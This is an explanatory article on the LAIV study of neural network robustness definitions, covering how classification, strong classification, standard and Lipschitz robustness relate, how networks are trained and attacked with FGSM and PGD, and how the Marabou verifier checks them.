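# The LAIV study of neural network robustness as a verification property

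## The question the study asked and the tools it used

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about how a trained neural network behaves over a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. The best-known such statement is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should leave the output roughly the same. In 2022 Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues published *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. Their starting point was that researchers in this field use "robust" in several senses, often without saying which, and that the literature lacked a systematic comparison. The paper writes four of these meanings as formulas and examines them in training, attack and proof.

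### Classifiers, adversarial examples and ε-balls

An image classifier is a function from one list of numbers to another. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels goes in as 784 brightness values. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those values by its own weights, sums the results, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. ReLU, a very common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and the last layer produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are on labelled examples. Most of the networks in the study are tiny. One of them, which sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes, has 784 inputs, a layer of 100 ReLU neurons,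 ten output scores and about 79,400 weights.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from correctly classified images and used an optimiser to find very small changes that would produce a different class. They succeeded for every image and network they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that plain linear classifiers have the same weakness. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied untrained convolutional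 networks, the type usually used for images, with random weights. They proved that, under mild conditions, a single short step along the gradient changes the predicted class with probability at least 0.95, so poor training is not the whole explanation.

To define "small change", Casadio and colleagues put an ε-ball around each image x̂. This ball, written B(x̂, ε), is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x̂, where distance is the largest change to any one pixel (the L∞ distance). If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the ball contains every picture made by shifting each of the 784 pixels up or down by at most a tenth of the range. Geometrically, it is a 784-dimensional cube, which two linear inequalities per pixel describe exactly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* why engineers work around individual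 images. Nobody has a precise definition of the set of pictures a network will receive in use, so engineers approximate it with small regions around the training images.

### What a verifier does

Given a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, a verifier tries to determine whether every input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as a search for a counterexample, an input that meets the input condition but whose output breaks the output condition. Finding one shows that the property is false, and a search that covers every possibility without finding one proves that it is true. Testing can't give that assurance, because it checks only finitely many of the infinitely many points in the ε-ball.

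A one-neuron network can illustrate the idea. In the slides of *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke (2020) train one to compute the logical "and" of two inputs. It outputs 1 if −0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the property is that the output stays at 1 whenever both inputs lie within ε of 1. With ε = 0.1, the sum is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.9, where it is exactly 0. The output there is still 1, so checking that one corner verifies the property for the entire ball. With ε = 0.11, the corner moves to (0.89, 0.89), where the sum is −0.01 and the output is 0, so this point is a counterexample.

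This shortcut fails for networks with hidden layers, because the output's slope can change wherever a ReLU neuron switches between passing its value on and returning 0. If one fixes the state of every ReLU in advance, the network becomes linear and one can answer the question with standard linear programming. But 100 ReLU neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 10³⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented an algorithm that avoids enumerating most of them. It works with a candidate solution that may temporarily violate some of the ReLU relations, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repair does not work. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each.

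Marabou, the verifier in the 2022 study, began as a re-implementation of Reluplex. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe a later version in *Marabou 2.0*. Before and during the search, the program computes an interval that must contain each neuron's value. If the whole interval is on one side of zero, the state of that neuron's ReLU is known, and the search does not need to split on it. Marabou looks for a violation of the property, so "SAT" (satisfiable) means that it has found a counterexample, and "UNSAT" means that none exists and the property holds. Version 2.0 can also produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer, which a separate program can check step by step.

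Verification is still hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known method solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of that argument and repaired them, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so a shallow design like that of the study's small networks does not avoid the worst case. The difficulty depends on the number of ReLU neurons, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time if that number has a fixed limit. The worst case is not typical, and Katz and colleagues report that their search could often ignore many of the ReLUs.

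### The question, and the cycle behind it

A verifier can confirm that a network is robust only if it is, and ordinary training does not make networks robust. *Property-driven Training* (Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the study, cites a network from earlier work that classified 99% of its images correctly but was not robust around any of them. Verification takes a lot of computation, which is wasted on such a network. The obvious remedy is to train for robustness first, and machine learning offers several ways to do so.

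These methods train for different kinds of robustness. Data augmentation, which adds perturbed copies of images to the training set, aims to keep the class unchanged (classification robustness, CR). Adversarial training, which uses the worst perturbation an attack can find, aims to bound the change in the output (standard robustness, SR). Lipschitz training aims to limit the change in the output in proportion to the change in the input (LR). Training with logical constraints can target various formulas, including one that requires a minimum score for the correct class (strong classification robustness, SCR). An engineer may therefore train a network for one property and then try to verify another. The study examines which kind of robustness each method trains for, and whether that training helps a verifier succeed.

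In the paper that accompanied the talk, Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) proposed the name "continuous verification" for this way of working. Conventional verification treats the program as given. The program's parts have meanings, so engineers can pick out the ones that matter and prove those correct. A neural network has no such parts, but many different networks will do the same job about equally well, and there is little reason to prefer one of them. If a proof fails, engineers can therefore discard the network and verify another.

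The result is a cycle in which the verifier tries to prove the property and, if it fails, the engineer retrains the network with that property as a constraint and runs the verifier again. Each retrained network must be verified anew because a proof applies only to one set of weights. The 2020 paper also allows other changes between rounds, such as shrinking the network or replacing its curved activation functions with piecewise-linear ones, while the 2022 study concentrates on retraining. Whether training and verification concern the same property was still an open question in 2025, when Cordeiro and colleagues drew them as parallel pipelines with no established link between their properties.

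### Three measures of success

Casadio and colleagues give three ways to measure how far a network is from satisfying a property around every image. Let P(x) be the condition that the property places on the network's output at x, let N be the number of images x̂ in the training set, and let I(…) equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Each outer sum runs over all N images.

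Constraint satisfaction = (1/N) · Σ I(P(x) for every x in B(x̂, ε))

Constraint security = (1/N) · Σ I(P(A(x̂)))

Constraint accuracy = (1/N) · Σ (1/n) · Σ I(P(x)), where the inner sum runs over n random points x in B(x̂, ε)

Constraint satisfaction is the share of images for which the property holds at every point in the surrounding ball. Only a verifier can establish this, and the computation is not feasible for some networks and properties. In constraint security, A is an attack that starts from x̂ and returns the most damaging point it can find in the ball. The study uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss. Constraint accuracy is meant to estimate how often an ordinary user, rather than an attacker, would encounter a violation.

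The one-neuron network shows how much constraint satisfaction, constraint security and constraint accuracy can differ. It has four training points: (1, 1), which should give 1, and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which should give 0. Suppose ε = 0.11 and the output must be correct throughout the ball around each point. The property holds around the last three points and fails around (1, 1), so constraint satisfaction is 75%. An attack that lowers both inputs together finds the violation at (0.89, 0.89), so constraint security is also 75%. A weaker attack that changes one input at a time would miss it, giving a constraint security of 100%. The property fails in about 0.4% of the ball around (1, 1), so uniform random sampling across all four balls gives a constraint accuracy of roughly 99.9%.

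Satisfaction can never exceed either of the other two, because a property that holds everywhere in the ball also holds at whatever point an attack or a random draw picks. Either security or accuracy can be the higher of the two. Measured security depends on the strength of the attack, and a better attack can only lower it towards satisfaction. Measuring security takes much less computation than measuring satisfaction, though, and the 2022 paper uses it to tune training and form hypotheses before turning to Marabou. The researchers behind DL2, the system from which the study takes its translation of formulas into losses, use "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and colleagues call constraint security.

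With random sampling, Casadio and colleagues measured a constraint accuracy of 100% for SR and over 98% for SCR. They called such scores deceptively high and left the measure out of the rest of the analysis. A single weighted sum over 784 pixels, with weights of equal size, shows why random sampling can miss the worst case in high dimensions. If each pixel can move by up to ε, an attacker who pushes every pixel in the harmful direction shifts the sum by 784 units, where a unit is ε times the size of the weight. Random noise pushes some pixels one way and some the other, so most of it cancels and the standard deviation of the shift is only about 16 units. The attacker's shift is about 48 standard deviations from the mean, too far for any realistic number of random draws to reach.

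Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same thing in practice. On a small digit classifier, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. A figure near 100% therefore shows that independent pixel noise rarely breaks these networks. But it is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, and it cannot be used to distinguish a well-trained network from a badly trained one if both score about 100%.

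### How the paper developed

The work came out of the Lab for AI and Verification (LAIV), which started at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh in March 2019. The first version, "Property-driven Training: All You (N)Ever Wanted to Know About", appeared as a preprint on 3 April 2021. Its authors were Marco Casadio, Matthew Daggitt, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Wen Kokke, Daniel Kienitz and Rob Stewart, all of Heriot-Watt, with Kokke also at the University of Edinburgh. The preprint already contained the four definitions (SCR was then called "approximate classification robustness"), the three measures, and the experiments with training and attacks.

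Casadio and colleagues defined constraint satisfaction in the preprint but left verification experiments with it for future work, as out of scope. They added that first trials with Marabou had confirmed how hard it is for any training method to score well on constraint satisfaction.

The revised version of 13 July 2022 adds Marabou's results for the trained networks. It also has the new title and presents robustness as a property to verify, where the preprint had presented it in terms of knowledge representation. Kienitz and Stewart are no longer listed as authors, and Guy Katz, Guy Amir and Idan Refaeli of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have been added. Katz, the first author on *Reluplex*, had helped build Marabou's forerunner. By 2024, everyone listed on the 2022 paper except Casadio had also co-written *Marabou 2.0*.

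## Choosing a definition of robustness

Constraint satisfaction, security and accuracy can measure any property, so an engineer has to choose the property first. The four definitions that Casadio and colleagues compare all cover every input x in the ε-ball around an image x̂, but they differ in what they require of the network's output f(x).

### The four formulas

Let c be the true class of x̂, and let f(x)_c be the score that the network gives to class c. Double bars, as in ‖x − x̂‖, stand for the largest change in any one entry: a pixel for inputs, a score for outputs. (The study also allows other output distances.) For every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, the definitions require:

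- CR(ε): arg max f(x) = c
- SCR(ε, η): f(x)_c ≥ η
- SR(ε, δ): ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ
- LR(ε, L): ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖

Arg max picks the class with the highest score, so CR means that the network gives the right answer for every input in the ball. The formula does not specify how to treat ties. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter on Vehicle, LAIV's language for writing such properties, requires the correct class to score strictly higher than every other.

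SCR requires the correct class's score to be at least η and places no limits on the other scores. SR limits how far any score may move, up or down, to δ. LR makes that limit L times the size of the perturbation. With L = 10, a pixel change of 0.01 may move a score by at most 0.1, and a pixel change of 0.1 may move it by at most 1. The study uses ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10, on networks whose scores run from −100 to 100.

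### True label or own output

CR and SCR refer to the true class, while SR and LR compare f(x) with f(x̂), the network's own output on the unperturbed image. In the 2021 preprint, the formulas for SR and LR used the true label y instead of f(x̂), although the text already included the argument for the change. Training adds a penalty for wrong answers to a penalty for breaking the property, each with its own weight. If the property uses the true label, the second penalty also punishes wrong answers. Training then penalizes a network that is steady around an image but misclassifies it as if it were not robust, and the two weights no longer control accuracy and robustness separately.

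The old LR formula had a worse problem. When x = x̂, the right-hand side is 0, so the network's output has to equal the label exactly. A perfectly steady network that gave the correct class 0.99 instead of the label's 1 would fail for every value of L.

Comparing with f(x̂) also has a drawback, because SR and LR then do not measure correctness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model is confidently wrong, a certificate of stability guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. For example, a network that returns the same scores for every image satisfies SR with δ = 0 and LR with L = 0 around every image. CR can hold only around images the network classifies correctly, since x̂ lies in its own ball, so with ten equally common classes this network satisfies CR around at most a tenth of the images.

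Usage varies in other papers. Both *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) define local robustness as keeping the class that the network predicts for x̂. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call that "robust" and use "astute" for a network that gives the true class throughout the ball. The choice affects comparisons of published percentages, because an image that a network assigns to the same wrong class throughout the ball counts as a success only under the predicted-class definition.

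### LR implies SR, with a matching limit

If a network satisfies LR(ε, L) around an image, it also satisfies SR(ε, εL). The proof takes one line. For any x in the ball,

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ L · ε.

With the study's values, LR guarantees that no score moves by more than 0.1 × 10 = 1, whereas SR allows 10. LR is therefore ten times as strict as SR at the edge of the ball, and stricter still near the centre. Any experiment that compares the two with these values changes the strictness as well as the definition.

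SR does not imply LR for a given L, but the paper overstates the gap. Casadio and colleagues write that some SR networks are not LR for any L, because for any fixed L one can make the distance between x and x̂ small enough to violate the inequality. This is true of some functions, such as the square root of |x|, which gets steeper without limit as x approaches 0, but not of the networks in the study. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, each with a finite slope, so the steepest slope gives an L for which the inequality holds however close x and x̂ are. Brau and colleagues state that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention layers has a finite L. A 2025 follow-up by Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, also notes that ReLU networks are Lipschitz-continuous. Some methods compute the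 smallest such L exactly, and *ExLipBaB* (2026) extends one of them to piecewise linear networks in general.

What does hold is that no single L serves all SR networks. A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show it:

f(x) = ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − δ)

The output is 0 for negative x, rises with slope k until it reaches δ, and stays there. It never differs from its value at x̂ = 0 by more than δ, so SR(ε, δ) holds for every k. On the rising part, the output change is exactly k times the input change, so for any L fixed in advance, a network with k > L violates LR. With δ = 10 and k = 1,000, the output reaches 10 at x = 0.01, where LR with L = 10 allows a change of only 0.1. The same network satisfies LR with L = 1,000.

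So the claim by Flinkow and colleagues that LR is the strongest form of robustness needs two qualifications. LR(0.1, 1,000) guarantees only SR(0.1, 100), which is much weaker than the SR constraint in the study. LR alone also does not imply CR for any value of L, and the network with constant scores is a counterexample.

Engineers can check a weaker property in place of full LR. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes using Marabou to check a fixed limit on the output change. Any counterexample to this weaker property is also a counterexample to LR, but a proof of it does not establish LR.

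LR around one point is also weaker than Lipschitz continuity, the standard mathematical condition, because it compares each perturbed input x only with x̂, not with other perturbed inputs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) gives a function that satisfies LR at 0 with L = 1 but is discontinuous everywhere except 0. The two conditions coincide only if LR holds around every possible input.

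### SCR implies CR only for probabilities

The paper's argument that SCR implies CR assumes that the network ends in a softmax layer. Softmax turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which can be read as probabilities. If the correct class has a probability of at least η throughout the ball, and η is above 0.5, the other classes together have less than 0.5. None of them can then have a higher probability than the correct class, so CR holds.

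With a lower threshold, the correct class can meet the threshold and still lose. If η = 0.4, the correct class can have 0.42 and a wrong one 0.45. At any useful threshold, the correct class can also win without reaching it. With ten classes, a correct class at 0.3 wins easily if the other nine have about 0.08 each, but it falls short of a threshold of 0.52.

The study's own networks have no softmax layer because Marabou could not handle one. They end with a clamp that limits scores to between −100 and 100, so requiring the correct class to score at least 0.52 guarantees very little. If the correct class scores 1 and a wrong class scores 60, the output satisfies SCR but the answer is wrong. The answer is right but fails SCR if the correct class scores −1 and all others score −5. Neither property implies the other for raw scores, so the paper's theoretical ordering of SCR above CR does not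 apply to the networks it trains.

### Where SR and CR disagree

Casadio and colleagues say that CR and SCR cannot be ordered this way relative to SR and LR. They illustrate this with two imaginary pictures of a handwritten 7. The network gives the first an 85% chance of being a 7 and the second only 51%. Each picture then undergoes a small perturbation, with two possible outcomes. To make the example checkable, we assume that all the remaining probability belongs to the digit 9 and that SR allows a change of 10 percentage points (δ = 0.1).

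| Chance of a 7 before | Chance of a 7 after | Change within the SR limit? | Still a 7, as CR requires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | yes | yes |
| 85% | 45% | no | no |
| 51% | 91% | no | yes |
| 51% | 49% | yes | no |

SR and CR agree on the clear picture but disagree both times on the ambiguous one, where the LAIV study sides with SR. It treats a change of two points as harmless even though it flips the class, and a jump from 51% to 91% as an error that CR does not detect.

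Whether that is right depends on how the output is used. If a sorting machine acts on the digit alone, the change to 9 sends a letter to the wrong place, while the rise to 91% has no effect. If the machine passes every reading below 90% to a person, the rise is the more serious failure, because an ambiguous digit now goes unchecked.

The authors also say that SR and CR agree around images with high confidence. High confidence can make SR imply CR, but it can't make CR imply SR. For example, a fall in confidence from 85% to 60% that leaves the class unchanged is allowed by CR but breaks the SR limit.

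### How large a lead SR needs

SR(ε, δ) implies CR if the correct class leads every other class by more than 2δ on the unperturbed image. Within the ball, the correct class's score can fall by at most δ and any other class's score can rise by at most δ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2δ and stays positive, as CR requires. This derivation is an addition to the paper's analysis.

In the digit example, 2δ is 20 points. SR therefore guarantees the class of the clear picture, which has a lead of 70 points, but not that of the ambiguous one, which has a lead of 2. For the study's raw scores, SR with δ = 10 guarantees the class only if the lead is more than 20. If a network satisfied LR with L = 10, a lead of just over 2 would be enough.

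A slightly different form of this reasoning is well known in the literature on Lipschitz networks. If L is valid everywhere, the class cannot change within a radius equal to the lead divided by 2L. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) states this for the L∞ distance, and Brau and colleagues present a general theorem that reduces to it.

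A similar calculation, also added here, links the definitions in the other direction when the outputs are probabilities. If SCR(ε, η) holds, the probability of the correct class stays between η and 1, and that of every other class stays between 0 and 1 − η. No probability can then change by more than 1 − η, so SCR(ε, 0.52) implies SR(ε, 0.48). A limit of 0.48 is loose, but η = 0.95 would give a tight limit of 0.05. The two pairs of definitions are therefore related once one accounts for the parameters and the lead.

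A second derivation, which is not in the paper, shows how much SR depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten keeps the classes in the same order, so the network makes the same decisions and CR holds for exactly the same images. But every change in a score is a tenth as large, so a network that satisfied only SR(ε, 100) now satisfies SR(ε, 10). LR becomes easier to satisfy for the same reason. If the scores originally ran from −100 to 100, dividing them by 20 makes them run from −5 to 5. No score can then change by more than 10, so SR(ε, 10) holds trivially for every such network and every ε.

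A value such as δ = 10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of the scores and, above all, the typical lead. The ratio of the lead to the largest movement does not depend on the scale. SCR on raw scores has the opposite weakness, since multiplying all scores by ten raises any positive score below the floor closer to it or over it.

### The authors' criteria and their advice

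Besides logical strength, Casadio and colleagues compare the definitions by how easy they are to interpret, whether one would want them to hold everywhere, and whether they can be used as a training loss. The table gives their ratings, plus three rows that follow from the formulas.

| | CR | SCR | SR | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second parameter | none | η | δ | L |
| Reference point | true class | true class | own output | own output |
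| Interpretability | high | medium | medium | low |
| Desirable for all inputs | no | no | yes | yes |
| Available as a loss | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Suitable networks | classifiers | classifiers | any | any |
| Same result if all scores shrink tenfold | yes | no | no | no |

CR is the easiest to interpret because ε is its only parameter. An engineer can explain δ as a change in the output and η as a level of the output. LR is the hardest to interpret because L relates a distance between images to a distance between outputs, and in most applications nobody can say what L should be. The LAIV study nevertheless treats LR as the most desirable property.

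CR cannot be used as a loss because it depends on arg max. As the weights change, the predicted class stays constant and then jumps, so training has no gradient to follow. SCR came into use as a substitute that provides a gradient.

The criterion of desirability concerns decision boundaries, the places where the predicted class changes. CR is undesirable around every possible input. If it held everywhere, one could move from any picture of a shirt to any picture of a shoe in steps smaller than ε without the class changing, so the network would have to give every input the same class. Wurm shows that allowing ties avoids this, but only for artificial functions with a strip between classes where both are equally good answers. Requiring CR on a dataset therefore assumes that no image lies close to a boundary. If many do, the authors expect training for CR to reduce accuracy.

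They conclude that engineers should avoid CR and SCR if possible. Much of their support for this comes from training. The missing slope and the muddled weights are good reasons not to use CR or SCR as a training penalty, but a verifier needs neither slopes nor weights. Only the argument about ambiguous images applies to choosing what to verify.

The preprint acknowledges that most datasets give each image a single label, so the assumption behind CR is usually valid. Two labelled images make CR contradictory only if their classes differ and their balls overlap, which requires the images to be at most 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues measured the distances in four image datasets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, while 2ε is 0.2. The distance was smallest relative to ε in SVHN, a set of house numbers, where it was 0.094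 and 2ε was 0.062, after the researchers excluded three faulty examples.

They also proved that such gaps guarantee that an accurate and robust classifier exists. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest example of that class and picks the class with the lowest score. A perturbation of size ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the right class stays nearest as long as the gap exceeds 2ε. This classifier satisfies CR and also has a small L.

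Their four datasets did not include Fashion MNIST, the set of clothing pictures used in the LAIV study. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) reports that Fashion MNIST's classes 3 and 7, dresses and sneakers, are very well separated in L∞ distance. Shirts and T-shirts would be a harder test. Gaps between labelled images also do not rule out a single picture that people would find hard to classify.

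Computational difficulty gives no reason to prefer one definition, because Wurm proved that checking CR, SR or LR is equally hard in the worst case for ReLU networks and L∞ distance. He also showed how to turn an SR question into a CR question about a larger network. The larger network contains the original network and a copy that computes f(x̂). It outputs all the differences between their scores, in both directions, and a constant δ. SR holds exactly when δ is always the largest output.

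Most work on verifying neural networks concerns CR, according to Flinkow and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 study. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the rules of the field's annual competition, which encode robustness as a search for an input on which the network predicts any other class. LAIV's tutorial for Vehicle works through CR in detail and leaves the other definitions as exercises. It warns that Marabou accepts only one occurrence of a network in a specification, which is awkward for SR and LR because their formulas contain f twice. For a known image, one can compute f(x̂) beforehand and enter it as a constant.

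CR is therefore the natural property to verify for an image classifier whose users act on the predicted class, whichever property the engineer trains for. CR has no equivalent for networks without classes. Flinkow and colleagues trained a drone controller that outputs one number, the position of the drone's centre of mass, and for this network they used LR with L = 0.3 and explicit limits on the output.

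## Training for a definition and testing the result by attack

After choosing a definition of robustness, an engineer trains a network that might satisfy it. Casadio and colleagues matched each of the main training methods to the definition it targets, trained networks with most of these methods, and attacked the networks with PGD.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation can use any change that leaves the right answer the same, such as noise, a shift or a rotation. It suits CR because each altered copy of an image gives the network another point in the ε-ball with its correct class. The engineer has to choose ε, a distance measure and a way of picking the copies. The study added two altered copies of each image, both within 0.1 of the original. It picked them at random in one version and with an attack called FGSM in the other.

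### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Ordinary training calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights downhill. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, leaves the weights alone and moves the pixels uphill:

x = x̂ + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one per pixel, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, with slopes of 0.3 and −2. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises the first pixel to 0.6 and lowers the second to 0.4. The sizes of the slopes don't matter, because under the L∞ distance every pixel can move by the full ε. If the loss were linear, this one step would reach the point in the ball with the highest loss.

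The loss of a real network bends, so a slope measured at x̂ may point the wrong way further out. PGD therefore takes several smaller steps, measures the slopes again after each one, and moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. (The formula in the 2022 paper simply repeats FGSM and omits the smaller steps and the return to the ball.)

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss in its ball:

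max L(x, y) over all x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε

At each training step, PGD searches for the point with the highest loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. PGD may miss this maximum, so the network may train on a point with a lower loss.

Casadio and colleagues interpret adversarial training as training for SR. The match is loose because the adversarial training formula contains the true label y but neither δ nor the network's own output f(x̂). For a single image, the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the largest loss in the ball is at most 0.65, then p is at least 0.52 throughout the ball, which is SCR with the study's threshold. SR follows only as a by-product, because a high minimum for one probability limits how much all of them can change. This calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests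 that adversarial training serves SCR at least as directly as SR.

### Constraint loss

Constraint loss starts from a formula and turns it into a penalty. The total loss is

L* = αL + βL_C

where L is the ordinary loss, L_C is the constraint loss, and α and β are their weights. The study takes its translation from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*. The basic rule turns "t is at most t′" into max(0, t − t′), which is zero if the statement is true and otherwise equals the size of the violation. "And" becomes a sum of penalties and "or" becomes a product, so a conjunction costs nothing only if both parts hold, and a disjunction costs nothing if either does. To handle "for every x in the ball", the system uses PGD to look for a violation and applies the penalty at the point it finds.

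For SR and LR, the rule gives these penalties at a perturbed image x:

- SR: max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ)
- LR: max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − L · ‖x − x̂‖)

In the second line, L is the Lipschitz limit, not the loss. The table applies both formulas to invented examples, using the study's values of δ = 10 and L = 10.

| Distance of x from x̂ | Largest change in a score | SR penalty | LR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
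| 0.1 | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.2, the first row adds 0.8 to the total loss under SR and 2.6 under LR. For comparison, a network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of about 2.3. SR training stops reducing the change in the scores once it falls to 10, while LR training continues until the change reaches 1 at the edge of the ball.

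Specialised methods for LR also exist. One adds a projection step to training that keeps each layer's weight matrix within a set limit. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' limits is a valid L for the whole network. Another method formulates training as a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices. Casadio and colleagues mention these methods but did not run them. They trained their LR network with constraint loss.

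Training with a constraint loss is slow because it involves searching for violations. When Fischer and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST to give the correct class a high score throughout the ball, using 50 PGD steps per image, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 533 seconds, compared with 14 seconds without the constraint.

### Whether CR can be a loss

Casadio and colleagues write that DL2 cannot express CR, because arg max provides no gradient for training. They instead use SCR, whose penalty, max(0, η − f(x)_c), falls steadily as the correct class's score rises towards η.

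This obstacle is only notational, however. "The predicted class is c" means "every other class scores less than c", which is a conjunction of comparisons that DL2 can translate. Fischer and colleagues make this substitution in the part of DL2 that searches for inputs. Ignoring ties, the CR penalty is the sum of max(0, f(x)_i − f(x)_c) over the wrong classes i. For example, if the correct class scores 3, two others score 5 and 4, and the rest score below 3, the penalty is 2 + 1 = 3.

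Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained networks with this penalty on MNIST at ε = 0.2. Averaged over five runs, the networks classified 97.1% of test images correctly, and for 70.4% of test images an attack found no nearby violation of CR. That 70.4% had a standard deviation of 34 points, so the method works, but its results vary widely between runs.

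The 2022 study used data augmentation to represent CR, on the assumption that a CR loss was impossible. Its comparison of "CR" with SCR is therefore also a comparison of training methods, since augmentation adds two copies of each image while SCR training runs a fresh PGD search at every step. A weaker result for augmentation can't show that CR is the weaker property to train for.

Fischer and colleagues print the constraint as a lower limit of 0.52 on the logarithm of a probability, but that logarithm can never exceed 0. They report that over 99.9% of images satisfied the constraint under attack, so their program must have applied the threshold to some other quantity.

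### Data, networks and accuracy

Fashion-MNIST, the set of clothing pictures, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The second dataset is a reduced version of GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. Casadio and colleagues kept ten of its roughly 40 classes, cropped the pictures, converted them to greyscale and resized them to 48 × 48 pixels. The reduced set has 12,660 training and 4,170 test images.

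Each small network had a single hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons. The researchers trained each one for 100 epochs in batches of 128 images, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. For constraint loss they set α = 1, β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The baseline used cross-entropy alone. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed test images.

| Training method | GTSRB (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
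| Baseline | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| Augmentation, random | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| Augmentation, FGSM | 94.5 | 88.8 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 85.1 |
| Constraint loss, SR | 93.3 | 88.2 |
| Constraint loss, SCR | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Constraint loss, LR | 93.1 | 86.6 |

Adversarial training reduces accuracy by far the most. On GTSRB, accuracy falls from 92.4% to 83.5%, or about 370 more misclassified signs. The method discards the loss on the original images, whereas constraint loss keeps it at full weight, and this may explain much of the difference. Dataset size may also matter. Casadio and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappeared as the training set grew, and the GTSRB set is about a fifth the size of Fashion-MNIST.

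Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. The paper gives one figure per network, and with test sets of this size the standard error is about 0.3 points for Fashion-MNIST and 0.4 for GTSRB. LR training's 1.6-point drop on Fashion-MNIST is probably real, but it doesn't recur on GTSRB.

### What the attacks found

In the paper, an "SR attack" is a PGD attack that succeeds if it finds a point violating SR. SCR and LR attacks are defined the same way. The researchers plotted constraint security, the share of images for which the attack fails, against the size of the attack.

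Adversarial training gave the best defence against both SR and SCR attacks, so these results cannot show which of the two it trains for. Constraint loss with LR came next, and constraint loss with SR also helped against both attacks. Training with SCR did not improve resistance to SR attacks.

The LR network always had higher constraint security than the SR network against SR and LR attacks. The authors take this as confirmation that training for a stronger property helps with a weaker one. But the LR limit was also ten times as strict as the SR limit. The study did not include a network trained for SR with δ = 1, which would have separated the effect of the property from that of the stricter limit. The study's practical advice still holds for the values it used. An engineer who wants SR with δ = 10 does better to train with the LR penalty at L = 10.

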